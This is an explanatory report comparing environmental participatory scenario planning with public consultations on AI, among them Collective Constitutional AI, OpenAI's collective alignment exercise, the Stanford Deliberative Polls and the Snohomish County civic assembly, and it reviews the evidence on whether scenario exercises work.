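# Lessons from participatory scenario exercises for public input into AI values

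## What is a participatory scenario exercise?

A participatory scenario exercise is a structured process in which people affected by an issue help build and discuss several stories of how the future might unfold. The issue usually concerns a place and what it provides, such as a watershed, a fishery or a national park with villages inside it. Over some months, residents, officials, business owners and researchers meet in workshops and work out what could change the place over the next ten or twenty years. They write a few contrasting accounts of its future and discuss what people should do now. Most researchers call the method participatory scenario planning. The convener is the body that commissions the process, sets its question and usually pays for it. The facilitator is the person, or sometimes the software, that runs the discussion. In environmental work, a university team often does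 both jobs.

AI developers and governments now ask the public how AI systems should behave and what AI policy should prioritise. Some developers also publish a behaviour document, a written statement of how their models should act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. The public's answers could in principle change these documents. Anyone running such a consultation has to decide whom to invite, how far to steer them, and what anyone is obliged to do with the answers. Environmental researchers have been making these decisions for more than two decades and have written a fair amount about what went wrong.

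### Scenarios and forecasts

*Scenario Planning* (Peterson, Cumming and Carpenter, 2003), written for conservation biologists, defines a scenario as "a structured account of a possible future". A forecast, by contrast, is a best estimate of what will happen. A forecaster might say that a lake will probably be half a metre lower in twenty years. A scenario writer would describe one future with a low lake and another with a full one, in enough detail for people to picture living beside it, without saying which was likelier. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' panel on climate science, requires a scenario to be coherent, internally consistent and plausible, and to have no likelihood attached.

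Peterson and colleagues turn to scenarios because they see three problems with ecological forecasts. When scientists rigorously estimate a forecast's uncertainty, they often find that very different outcomes are roughly equally likely. Forecasts also depend on forces that are hard to predict, above all human behaviour. And people who take a forecast seriously change what they do, which may make it wrong. Peterson and colleagues recommend scenarios when uncertainty is high and managers have little control over the system. Where uncertainty is low, or managers can experiment on the system, other methods may serve better.

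This means nobody can score a scenario the way they score a forecast. If the lake dries out, the story in which it stayed full was not a mistake. Evaluators have to ask whether the whole set of scenarios helped people think or choose, which is much harder to measure.

An exploratory scenario is a story that describes what could happen without saying what should. A normative scenario describes a future that people want or want to avoid. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of biodiversity, describes normative scenarios as starting with a clear objective, followed by a search for pathways to it. Exercises often mix what could happen with what people think should happen, which is a larger problem when the subject is values.

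### From nuclear strategy to lakes and forests

Scenario planning started in American military analysis after the Second World War. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, traces it from thermonuclear defence projects into corporate planning in the late 1960s. Much of this shift was due to Herman Kahn, who had worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military. In 1967 Kahn led an exercise at the Hudson Institute in which planners from Royal Dutch Shell tried out scenarios reaching to the year 2000.

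Shell made the method famous. In *Scenarios* (1985), Wack, the planner who ran the company's business environment division through the 1970s, credits scenarios with preparing Shell's managers for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on the scenario archives, treats the usual success story as partly myth. It also reports that Shell passed its first set of scenarios to policymakers in Britain and the United States to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. Scenarios were therefore used from early on both to think and to persuade, which is a reason to ask which purpose any given set served.

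Shell's scenarios were mainly for managers. But in the early 1990s, members of its planning group facilitated a series of three-day workshops at Mont Fleur in South Africa, where leaders from business, politics and civil society worked out four ways the end of apartheid might go. The workshops were meant to give participants with different goals a shared picture of the dangers.

Environmental researchers were taking up scenarios at about the same time. Oteros-Rozas, Martín-López and colleagues (2015), in *Participatory scenario planning in place-based social-ecological research*, date the growth to the previous 25 years. Conservationists adopted the method later, and Peterson and colleagues wrote in 2003 that they had made little use of it. Thorn, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic review of participatory scenario planning to envision mountain social-ecological systems*, found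 42 studies of exercises in mountain regions alone, 43% of them published between 2015 and 2017. More recently, Pusingha, Marchant and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging lessons on how participatory scenario planning can support sustainable land management*, reviewed 46 papers.

### The usual steps

There is no single procedure for a participatory scenario exercise. *Scenario planning for climate adaptation and management* (2024), a synthesis of four earlier reviews, describes one version with six stages and another with nine. The order below is common. The counts come from Oteros-Rozas and colleagues' comparison of 23 exercises that finished between 2003 and 2014. These exercises are not a random sample, and the researchers who ran them also provided the descriptions.

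Organisers begin by choosing a question and an area. Eleven of the 23 exercises used a political boundary, such as a municipality, and ten used a natural one, such as a watershed. The question determines what everybody will talk about. Peterson and colleagues want the participants to negotiate it, and warn that a dominant group often defines the problem narrowly to suit its own interests.

Organisers then decide whom to invite. They usually choose stakeholders, meaning people or organisations that affect an issue or are affected by it, instead of drawing names at random. In 19 cases, the researchers drew up the list with local people or with a lot of help from them. Twelve used formal techniques, such as a chart that plots each party's importance against its degree of concern.

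The group next lists drivers of change, which are forces, such as rainfall, migration or a law, whose course differs between scenarios. Participants helped name the drivers in all but two cases, mostly in workshops, and every team also took drivers from existing research. Lists of ten or fewer drivers were the most common, but the lists ranged from 2 drivers to 392, which suggests that people meant rather different things by the word. Ten exercises then ranked their drivers by criteria such as impact and relevance.

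Once a few drivers are chosen, participants or researchers write the storylines. Ten exercises used a two-driver matrix, which combines two extremes of one highly uncertain driver with two extremes of another to get four futures. Fifteen of the 23 exercises produced four scenarios, in line with the advice of Peterson and colleagues, who think that two rarely broaden people's thinking and that more than four confuse them. Drawings and made-up newspaper headlines help make the futures feel real.

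The group then checks whether the stories are plausible. The most useful way to do this is to consider every important actor in each story and ask whether they would really behave that way. For example, a draft might have families leaving after the fish disappear, until local residents explain that hardly anyone would go. Once the stories are plausible, the group discusses how existing policies would fare in each future and which measures would do tolerably well in all of them. Seven exercises also used back-casting, in which participants start from a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. Hamann, Hichert and Sitas add in *Participatory scenario planning* that the group should settle who is responsible for each step. In practice, organisers often return to earlier stages, since a failed plausibility check can mean revising the drivers or even the question.

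### An invented example

Suppose a small town wants to keep its lake fit for fishing and swimming over the next twenty years. Participants spend a day listing and ranking drivers, and they rank summer rainfall and control over access to the water highest. The town can't decide either one. Access depends on a case before the state's highest court, in which shoreline owners want the right to close the lake to everyone else.

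The exercise deliberately uses drivers that the town cannot control. Peterson and colleagues, who also use rainfall as their example, advise building scenarios around uncertainties that participants cannot influence. The things local people can influence go into the stories as possible responses. Combining the two drivers, each with two possible outcomes, gives the town four futures.

| | The lake stays open to the public | Shoreline owners control access |
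|---|---|---|
| **Wetter summers** | *Full House*: Visitors crowd the beaches. Heavy rain washes fertiliser off the fields and algae spread. | *Members Only*: The water is high and quiet. Townspeople lose their swimming place, and the fertiliser still arrives. |
| **Drier summers** | *Mud Ramp*: The boat ramp ends short of the water. Anglers crowd into the one deep basin and overfish it. | *Last Pool*: Owners pump what is left onto their lawns. They and the town fight over it in court. |

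The group now tests some proposals against the scenarios. A second boat ramp would be useful only in *Full House*, because it would end in mud in the dry futures and at a locked gate in *Members Only*. A fund to buy a strip of shore for public use would be money well spent if the owners win their case, but mostly wasted if they lose. Planting reeds and shrubs along the streams that feed the lake would help whoever controls the lake, because the planting happens upstream on farmland. The plants would catch fertiliser in wet years, when more of it washes down, and would still help in dry years, when there is less water to dilute whatever gets through. A public water-level gauge is cheap and would give both sides the same facts in any future. The group recommends the planting and the gauge now, and leaves the shore fund until the court has ruled.

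A measure that works in all four futures has been tested against only two drivers. The group hasn't considered how it would fare if, for example, an invasive mussel arrived or farm prices collapsed. Wack had a more basic complaint. An early trial at Shell's French company combined the supply of natural gas with the future of France's oil regulations to produce four scenarios, but these led only to "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions". Studying how the forces acted on one another helped, because it showed that some outcomes were close to inevitable and others impossible. A group can draw the matrix easily and feel finished when most of the work remains.

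Scenarios from real exercises are more complex. Peterson and colleagues describe three for the Northern Highland Lake District of Wisconsin, a region of 5,000 square kilometres that was filling up with second homes. In one, "Lake Mosaic", the residents of each lake form associations, some of which keep outsiders away. Most people think their own lake is well run, but no one manages what happens between the lakes. Strip malls that residents dislike spread through the region, and the fishing is poor nearly everywhere except on some lakes that have become effectively private.

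### Size, length and purpose

Participatory scenario exercises are small. The 23 that Oteros-Rozas and colleagues compared had between 14 and 167 participants, with a median of 50. A median of 22 people came to each workshop, so presumably many attended only some of the meetings, or organisers met different groups separately. The exercises had between 1 and 18 workshops, with a median of three, and a typical workshop lasted a day. The whole process took 2 to 60 months, with a median of 12. Someone who attended every workshop in a typical exercise would have spent about three days there over a year, which is far longer than a survey takes. The organisers still do most of the work, and they do it over the rest of the year.

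The researchers gave four main reasons for running the exercises. Nine wanted to support local decisions. The natural test for these is uptake, meaning that the results had a traceable effect on a decision and were not just received or mentioned. Six wanted participants to learn from one another and pool their knowledge. Evaluating these would mean comparing what people understood before and after, and they can succeed without changing any policy.

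Another five exercises brought stakeholders' views into a larger research project. They succeed if the views are accurate and improve the research, though the participants may get very little out of it. The last three aimed to make local people more aware of coming changes and to confront scepticism, for instance about climate change. They succeed if people change their minds in the direction the organisers hoped for. That may be a good aim where the science is settled, but it is a poor model for a process meant to find out what people value.

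The aims of a participatory scenario exercise are easily confused. Hamann and colleagues observe that the key objective is more often the collaborative process than the scenarios themselves. An organiser who believes this can honestly tell participants that the exercise succeeded, even if it didn't affect the decision they thought they were there to influence.

### Stakeholder groups and mini-publics

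People sit in most of these workshops because of their connection to the place. In the Wisconsin lake district, according to UW–Madison, the university's researchers worked with county and state officials, members of lake associations and Native American tribes, realtors, business owners, and both part-time and full-time residents. (The university counts four scenarios where the 2003 essay has three, probably because the scientists drafted a first set by themselves to get the conversation going.)

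A mini-public, by contrast, is a group of ordinary people chosen by lot, often balanced by age, sex and other traits, to learn about and discuss an issue. For the invented lake, a stakeholder group would include the water manager, a farmer from upstream, the head of the owners' association and someone who runs a bait shop. A mini-public would be fifty people drawn from the county's address list, perhaps five of whom have ever fished.

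The water manager knows what the pumps can do and has the authority to change something afterwards. Most of the fifty residents don't, and organisers have to spend time and money teaching them about the lake. But if the draw is fair and enough of the people invited agree to come, the residents give some idea of what the whole county would think after hearing the evidence. A stakeholder group cannot offer this, however varied it looks, because somebody chose its members for their stake. It also mixes people who already have power with people who have little, which creates a clear risk of elite capture, where the more powerful participants steer the process or its benefits. Selection by lot lowers that risk among participants, but a powerful convener still sets the question.

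Choosing participants and choosing their task are separate decisions. A mini-public could build scenarios, and a stakeholder group could vote on a list of proposals. Any comparison between environmental exercises and public processes on AI has to distinguish between the two decisions, because either could cause a difference in results.

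## How has the public been asked about AI behaviour and AI policy?

Companies have mostly asked the public how their own AI models should behave, for example whether a chatbot should give an opinion on a political dispute. Governments have asked what their AI policy should be, for example whether a county may let software talk to people who call 911. Either kind of question can be asked in different ways, and organisers' methods have ranged from a few minutes of clicking on a screen to three weekends in a classroom.

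### How should a chatbot behave?

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a constitution, which in 2023 was a list of written principles that a model used to choose between possible answers. That year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tested whether the public could write such a list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the exercise. The resulting models are long out of date, but people still compare later exercises with this one.

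A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and geography. The researchers had to rely on the company's demographic data, so they couldn't balance the sample by race. They also screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023, though this means about four in ten had not.

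Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) gives the task as "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an open-source platform where people agree, disagree or pass on short statements and write new ones for others to vote on. They had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them adapted from Anthropic's constitution. In pilots without examples, people had often been confused about what to write.

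The participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and proposals that no constitution could carry out. Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. Huang and colleagues give an average of 34, but that is the number of votes per submitted statement, not per person. At ten seconds a vote, casting 38 votes would take a little over six minutes.

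Polis also sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and in this case there were two. The researchers scored each statement *s* by what they call group-aware consensus (GAC). This is the estimated probability that a random member of group A agrees with the statement, multiplied by the same probability for group B:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid A, s) \times P(\text{agree} \mid B, s)$$

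Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates keeps the larger group from outvoting the smaller one. If 95% of group A and 40% of group B agree with a statement, it scores only 0.38, even if group A is so large that the statement would easily win an ordinary vote. Even a statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would score 0.72 and just miss the public constitution's cut-off of 0.723. The researchers set that cut-off by going down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own constitution contained.

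In August 2025, OpenAI published an exercise with about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries (*Collective alignment*, 2025). A third lived in the United States, and others in countries such as Mexico, India, Kenya and Japan. They all had to be able to read English, but could write in their own language. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably want different things from a chatbot, and prepared four answers to each. Three represented different opinions about the best reply, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI didn't ask participants to read its Model Spec.

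Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. For each prompt, they also scored a ready-made rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and wrote their own criteria. OpenAI's staff and models later turned these responses into proposed changes to the Model Spec, without checking the proposals with the participants.

Asking about particular answers makes it harder to agree on something vague. The 2023 public constitution includes the principle that the AI should be respectful, which hardly anyone would vote against. Two people who voted for it might still disagree about which of four replies to a grieving widow is the respectful one. The written reasons also help, because two people can rank the same answer last for opposite reasons. But OpenAI's participants could only react to prompts OpenAI chose, whereas anyone on Polis could raise a new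 subject after 30 votes.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a second round. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that it is investing in public feedback mechanisms like collective alignment. It has also released CoVal, a dataset that pairs prompts with criteria written by participants, but it is not clear that the company asked anyone new.

The project in *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Montréal, looks more like the environmental exercises. Mushkani spent two years working with 30 community organisations on a model that generates pictures of public spaces. The groups came up with 634 concepts of what makes a place good for them, which the project reduced to six criteria. It then collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images and used them to tune the model. When residents later judged the results, 700 judgements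 favoured the tuned model, 300 favoured the original, and 1,100, more than half, were neutral. But the participants had some say over the criteria they were judging by, while OpenAI's participants had this only in the rubrics they added themselves.

### What should an AI agent be allowed to do?

An AI agent is a system that plans and acts for its user, for instance by booking a flight. In November 2025, the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University ran a forum on agents with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists two guiding questions: how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. A company that sells agents would want answers to both, but neither covers whether there should be agents at all.

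The lab used Deliberative Polling, in which participants fill in a questionnaire, learn about the subject and discuss it, then fill in the questionnaire again. Organisers can see which answers changed, and they often give the same questions to a control group that did not take part, to check whether opinion was also shifting in the wider population.

According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people took part, in representative samples of the United States and India. They received briefing materials, talked in small groups on the lab's online platform and questioned experts in live sessions. Academics and non-profit organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project, had checked the materials for balance and accuracy. Some of these reviewers also served as experts.

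Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were open to these if the agent had safeguards, such as needing the user's approval before completing an action. They also preferred agents that ask about a user's cultural norms to agents that guess. The lab has announced a 2026 forum with more companies and a wider scope, but no results seem to be out yet. The Collective Intelligence Project ran a round on agents in Global Dialogues, its own series of public consultations, as it announced in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*.

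Meta had already used the method by itself. The *Science and Technology* page of Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses the lab, describes an earlier Meta forum on generative AI with 1,545 participants. Also in November 2025, Meta and the lab held a forum on AI wearables such as camera glasses, where participants discussed the trade-offs in sharing their data with these devices (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

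### What should governments do?

The same lab has tried Deliberative Polling on legislation. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that in October 2025 the lab asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado about the proposals in Colorado's consumer AI act. The act regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, not chatbots, so the poll's results have little bearing on those of the forum on agents, even though both used the same method.

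In May and June 2026, Snohomish County in Washington state went further and held a civic assembly on AI over three weekends. The county lies north of Seattle and has about 870,000 people. A civic assembly is a mini-public that meets for several days and writes recommendations. The idea came from 2025 reports by Cascade PBS and the radio station KNKX that city officials in the area were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. Several bodies shared the role of convener. The county council passed a resolution in support, five foundations funded the assembly, and Civic Genius, part of the National Civic League, organised and facilitated the meetings.

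The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* reports that the assembly was asked how the county should use AI to make services more effective and efficient. Some participants didn't want the county to use AI at all.

To recruit participants, Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters to random addresses and, according to National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, used a software tool to draw a representative group of 40. It also delivered about 250 invitations by hand to social service organisations and care providers to reach people without a permanent address. The organisers looked for a spread of ages, genders, ethnic groups and parts of the county. They paid each participant $500 and provided childcare. National Civic League's *Snohomish County is Showing us What Civics Looks Like* puts the work at roughly 40 hours, so the pay was about $12.50 an hour.

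Published accounts differ on how many people took part in the Snohomish County assembly. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 residents deliberated, while KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports 29. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* explains the difference. The organisers aimed for 40 people, 32 came on the first day, and 29 worked on the final recommendations. (Civic Marketplace, a company whose chief executive spoke to the assembly, supported their article.) More than a quarter of the intended group was therefore missing at the end. If the missing people had something in common, such as weekend shifts, the 29 may have represented the county less well than the intended 40 would have.

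On the first weekend, participants heard from specialists in technology, law and government, including a former prime minister of Norway. They also went through a list of the AI tools the county already had, including licence plate readers and a program that helps 911 operators decide what to ask. Several participants were surprised at how long the list was. The county executive kept county employees away to protect the independence of the process, but some participants and one of the councilmembers who had sponsored the assembly would have liked to hear from them.

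The second weekend included what the organisers called civic theatre. In one scene, a participant played a 911 caller who had to deal with both a heart attack and an automated operator that did not recognise how serious it was. In another, a resident confronted an elected official about data centres. Participants then wrote proposals, posted them on the walls and commented on one another's with sticky notes. One group wanted the county to drop any AI system with an error rate above 15%, and others thought 5% was a better limit. Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*, reports that there were eight facilitators, about one for every four people in the room.

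On the last weekend, the assembly edited its proposals and voted on them anonymously by phone. Thirty-five reached the 80% needed to pass. The participants wanted humans to make all final decisions and the county to tell residents when they are dealing with an AI system. They also asked for an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county staff. The sole unanimous proposal was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem.

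New America and Sanford both report more than 50 proposals. The total was probably well above that, since KNKX reports that several dozen others got between 50% and 80% support and went into the final report as having "broad support". A few participants also wrote environmental recommendations on their own time, and the facilitators agreed to add them as an appendix.

The group was so small that one vote could decide whether a proposal passed. A proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments, got 79%. If all 29 people voted, 23 supported it, and one more vote would have passed it.

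At the international level, there has so far been more advocacy for public participation than actual participation. The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. Connected by Data, a British organisation, is its interim secretariat, and its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly. In July 2026, the campaign launched a white paper and sent recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. In September, it held workshops for people who might organise assemblies, to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own. The campaign does not yet have a set of recommendations from the public. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a single global citizens' assembly independent of AI companies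 and national governments. Frazier (2026) interviews Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, on the subject in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*.

### Deliberation and preference collection

In deliberation, participants learn about an issue, give one another reasons and can change their minds before they answer. Preference collection means recording what each person already thinks and combining the answers. Huang and colleagues link the two to different schools of democratic theory. Social choice theory studies how to add up individual preferences, and deliberative theory developed partly in reaction to it.

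These exercises can be distinguished by whether participants could reply to one another. In Snohomish County, people spent most of three weekends doing so, and in the Stanford forums they could do so in small groups. In OpenAI's exercise they couldn't. OpenAI describes the study as designed to reveal individual preferences, and lists as a limitation that people judged each behaviour in isolation. They might, for example, have judged an erotic reply without thinking about children who use the same product, a concern that someone in a group of eight would probably have raised.

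Collective Constitutional AI is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) calls it "an online deliberative process". Huang and colleagues more carefully describe Polis as an attempt to combine the advantages of both approaches. Participants read statements by other people, and new ideas could spread that way. But Polis has no reply function, the statements came without supporting arguments, and participants did not hear from experts. It seems fairer to call the exercise a survey in which the respondents also write many of the questions.

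| Process | Recruitment | Learning | Discussion among participants | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults from a survey company, all familiar with generative AI | Instructions and a page of common questions | None, but participants voted on one another's statements | Votes on 275 short principles |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries | No separate learning stage | None | Rankings of answers, with reasons and criteria |
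| Stanford forum on AI agents, 2025 | 503 people in representative samples of the US and India | Briefing materials and live sessions with experts | Small groups online | Opinions after discussion |
| Stanford poll on Colorado's AI act, 2025 | 202 people across the US and 52 from Colorado | Briefing on the act's proposals | Small groups | Opinions after discussion, compared with control groups |
| Snohomish County assembly, 2026 | 40 sought by lot from 15,000 letters; 29 finished | Much of the first of three weekends, out of about 40 hours in all | In pairs, small groups and the full assembly | 35 recommendations with at least 80% support |

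The three deliberative processes in the table produced different kinds of answers. Participants in a Deliberative Poll talk with each other but fill in the final questionnaire alone, and the group never has to agree. The organisers also write the questions, so participants can raise new ideas only in discussion. In Snohomish County, participants wrote the proposals themselves and had to find wording that four out of five of them could accept. A council can turn such proposals into an ordinance, but the requirement for agreement also favours uncontroversial wording, and a reader of the 35 recommendations can't tell which ones people cared about most.

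Preference collection also has advantages. Participants never meet, so a confident speaker cannot sway them, and a sample of 1,000 people can show differences between groups that a sample of 29 cannot. It is also much cheaper per person, and a developer can use thousands of rankings directly to train or test a model. Immediate reactions may be what a developer needs to learn what users find annoying in a chatbot's tone. They are a weaker guide to questions that people have not thought about before, such as how much money an agent may spend without asking, because people's answers may change after ten minutes of conversation.

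Mushkani's thesis provides a little evidence of such changes. It also reports on small groups of Montréal residents who rated pictures of streets. Structured discussion brought their ratings closer together on some criteria but did not remove the disagreement. The larger of the two street studies had only 28 participants, and they were judging streets, so this doesn't show how far discussion would change opinions about AI. It does suggest that a developer who collects only first reactions will sometimes mistake disagreements that a conversation could have settled for firm ones.

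None of these processes asked participants to build scenarios in the sense environmental researchers use the word. The civic theatre in Snohomish County came closest, because it had people imagine what an AI system would be like for someone who depends on it. But each scene showed one situation, and participants did not work out what might lead to it or compare it with alternatives. Meta's forum on wearables included questions about devices ten years from now and about the use of AI glasses in public in a hypothetical future, but the organisers supplied the future for participants to react to. OpenAI calls its prompts scenarios, but each is a single request to a chatbot, with a reply to be judged by today's standards.

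## How good is the evidence that scenario exercises work?

A scenario exercise can succeed at four levels. Participants can learn something, their relationships can change, somebody can make a different decision, and real-world conditions can improve. In the invented lake town, the upstream farmer might learn how much fertiliser reaches the water and start talking to the head of the owners' association. The town might then pay for planting along the streams, and some years later the lake might have fewer algae.

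Each step depends on things outside the exercise. The council could run out of money for the planting, or the reeds could die. The algae could also decline because fertiliser became expensive, and the exercise would then get undeserved credit. Evidence is therefore harder to collect at each step, and researchers have collected much less of it.

*An Evaluation Framework for the Use of Scenarios in Urban Planning* (Goodspeed, 2017) similarly distinguishes psychological outcomes, such as learning, from institutional outcomes, such as new policies and habits of cooperation, and system outcomes, such as new laws or a city that meets its goals. Goodspeed found 17 empirical evaluations in urban planning, environmental management and business. Most often, the evaluators surveyed participants before and after a workshop. He names only three studies that looked for institutional outcomes and two that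 looked for system outcomes, including one that looked for both. The field is also small. Thomas Chermack took part in seven of the nine business studies and had devised the framework they used.

### Learning

Learning is the outcome with the most evidence. In his doctoral thesis, *Investigating the benefits of Participatory Scenario Planning for tackling social-ecological problems*, Poskitt (2017) reviewed 30 published cases, interviewed 16 people who run such exercises, and observed workshops in Dar es Salaam and Cape Town. He found reports of learning in 23 of the 30 cases. All 16 practitioners described it, and 10 of the 13 participants he interviewed in Dar es Salaam and all 13 in Cape Town did too. One teacher, for example, had worked out how poor management and primitive technology could leave a resource-rich country short of food.

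Poskitt thinks people learn in these workshops because others push them beyond their usual range of thinking. What they learn depends on what they already know and on whether they find the new information relevant and the process fair. This is plausible and would explain why two people can learn quite different things from the same workshop.

The figure of 23 out of 30 is weaker evidence than it looks. Poskitt kept only papers that clearly described the purported benefits of the method, so a paper about an exercise with no apparent benefits was unlikely to qualify. Academics who had been directly involved in the exercises wrote the papers. In at least one of the 23 cases, from Nicaragua, the researchers reported only their own learning, not the participants'.

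The workshop interviews are better evidence, because Poskitt was not one of the organisers. But he asked people how their understanding had changed, and people who have just spent two or three days at a workshop have a reason to find some change to report. People are also poor judges of how much they have learned. Poskitt acknowledges that he did not compare scenario workshops with other methods, and most people would probably learn something from three days with well-informed strangers even without writing scenarios.

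Studies that survey participants both before and after an exercise don't rely on people's memory of what they used to think, and they tend to find smaller effects. Among the studies Goodspeed reviews, Zegras and Rayle (2012) could not establish whether a transport planning project in Portugal had changed participants' view of the problem. Phadnis and colleagues (2015) found only modest changes in the judgements of professionals who worked with scenarios. Without a control group, even these changes could have other causes.

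Goodspeed describes one controlled experiment, in which Meissner and Wulf (2013) divided business students into four groups. One group did a full scenario process, one did part of it, one did conventional strategic planning and one was the control. The students who did the full process reported the best decisions and showed the largest reduction in framing bias, which is the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. The comparison with conventional planning is especially useful because it tests whether scenarios add anything to an ordinary planning session. But students doing a class exercise have nothing at stake, unlike a farmer discussing limits on fertiliser.

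Scenario exercises may also change people's minds without improving their judgment. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of research on how well scenarios work, describes laboratory experiments by Paul Schoemaker. In one, scenarios led people to consider a wider range of outcomes possible, which is helpful because people are usually overconfident. But Schoemaker also suggests that scenarios may owe some of their effect to the conjunction fallacy. People find a detailed story more credible, although every added detail makes it less likely. For example, a drought followed by a lawsuit can't be more probable than a drought alone. A workshop could therefore convince participants with a detailed story without teaching them anything.

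### Relationships

There is less evidence that exercises change relationships. Oteros-Rozas and colleagues compared 23 exercises. Thirteen of the research teams listed learning among the strengths, 11 listed new partnerships, and four listed greater social cohesion. The teams were assessing their own exercises, and in many cases the partnerships included the researchers.

Surveys of participants again show weaker results. Goodspeed reports that the Portuguese project produced modest changes in who worked with whom. At scenario workshops in Indonesia and Papua New Guinea, participants mostly reported innovative ideas. Fewer than 20% reported new contacts, new information or new sources of funds, although many said they had identified potential partners. A survey on the last day can't establish much about relationships, because participants have not yet worked with these potential partners.

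Goodspeed also interviewed two city employees who had attended a pair of scenario workshops in Denver in 2016. One valued the chance to talk honestly with colleagues about what worried them, and the other thought the workshops had helped departments work together. But the process was short, and one of them said that afterwards "everybody goes back to their jobs".

### Decisions and conditions on the ground

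In a 2009 review for the European Environment Agency, RAND researchers found "little compelling evidence" for the significant claims often made about the benefits of scenarios. Not all of the 52 works they reviewed test whether scenarios help. Four classify types of scenario, only seven review how long-term analysis affects decision-making, and many of the rest are case studies or theory. The researchers found no study that later checked whether organisations that used scenarios had chosen strategies that held up better.

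They also questioned whether scenarios prepare people for surprises. In a comparison of 22 sets of scenarios, half included no sudden break with existing trends, so those sets could hardly prepare people for one.

The reviewers found one empirical study that linked the use of scenarios to an organisation's performance. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) surveyed British water companies and IT consultancies. Of the 28 water companies, 22 replied, of which 17 used scenarios and only 5 did not. Scenario users tended to have higher returns on capital but worse customer service, and neither result had strong statistical support. Among the IT consultancies, the 50 that used scenarios had clearly better profits and returns on capital than the 50 that didn't.

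According to the review's main text, scenario use was associated with higher profits and returns in both industries. Its bibliography entry is more cautious about the water companies, and is the more reliable version. Goodspeed relays several objections that Harries raised in 2003. One is that Phelps and colleagues did not examine other differences between the firms that could explain both their planning and their profits. A well-run consultancy, for instance, may be both more profitable and more likely to use scenarios. Another is that average profits are the wrong measure, because scenarios should help most in a crisis. The study was also limited to companies, which do not have to reconcile the interests of groups such as fishermen and shoreline owners.

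Studies of public exercises are just as inconclusive. According to Goodspeed's summary, Zapata (2013) found that the Valley Futures Project in California had deeply changed how some participants thought, but that few long-term changes followed in their organisations. This is direct evidence that learning need not lead to decisions. Allred and Chakraborty (2015) checked a regional plan for Sacramento seven years after its adoption. Only 14 of 29 local governments had updated their own general plans by then, so the other 15 had no new plan that the regional plan could have influenced. The researchers also looked at where builders had applied for permits, but not at whether the region as a whole was doing better by the plan's criteria.

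Even a visible change can mislead an evaluator. A scenario project in Lockhart, Texas, produced a plan that included rebuilding a major street with bicycle lanes and pavements. The work was under way when Goodspeed looked into it, but the street project was older than the plan, which had incorporated it. An evaluator who compared the plan's proposals with what the city had built would have wrongly counted the street as a success for the plan.

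Evaluators can also underestimate an exercise's influence. Goodspeed points out that people may come to take an idea for granted and stop citing the plan it came from. Searching official documents for the exercise's name will then miss some of its influence.

### Would more evaluation reveal more success?

Oteros-Rozas and colleagues suggest that exercises may achieve more than anyone has recorded. How far to trust this suggestion depends on how they collected their 23 cases. A core group started the comparison at a research conference in 2014 and found further cases by asking colleagues. The principal investigators then answered a 75-question survey about their own exercises and clarified their answers in a second round. The group sought cases from a wide variety of places, but its method was unlikely to pick up failed exercises that the organisers didn't want to discuss.

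The survey also asked for at least five strengths and at least five weaknesses, so the answers show what investigators thought of when prompted rather than whether they considered an exercise good on balance. Of the 23 teams, 20 listed technical weaknesses.

Of the 23 teams, 11 monitored the impact of their exercise. Eight of these stopped when the project ended, and the three that continued were all led by the same research group. Eleven teams said they lacked the time, staff or money to monitor anything. Yet 21 teams said they had enough resources to achieve their goals, which presumably did not include measuring impact.

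Oteros-Rozas and colleagues report both that 15 cases had an evaluation and that 20 had no formal one. According to their appendix, 15 teams used some method of evaluation, such as interviews or a questionnaire, but only three carried out a formal evaluation. The appendix also gives the strength of the evidence for an impact within a year and, for the 17 projects that had ended more than a year earlier, after that.

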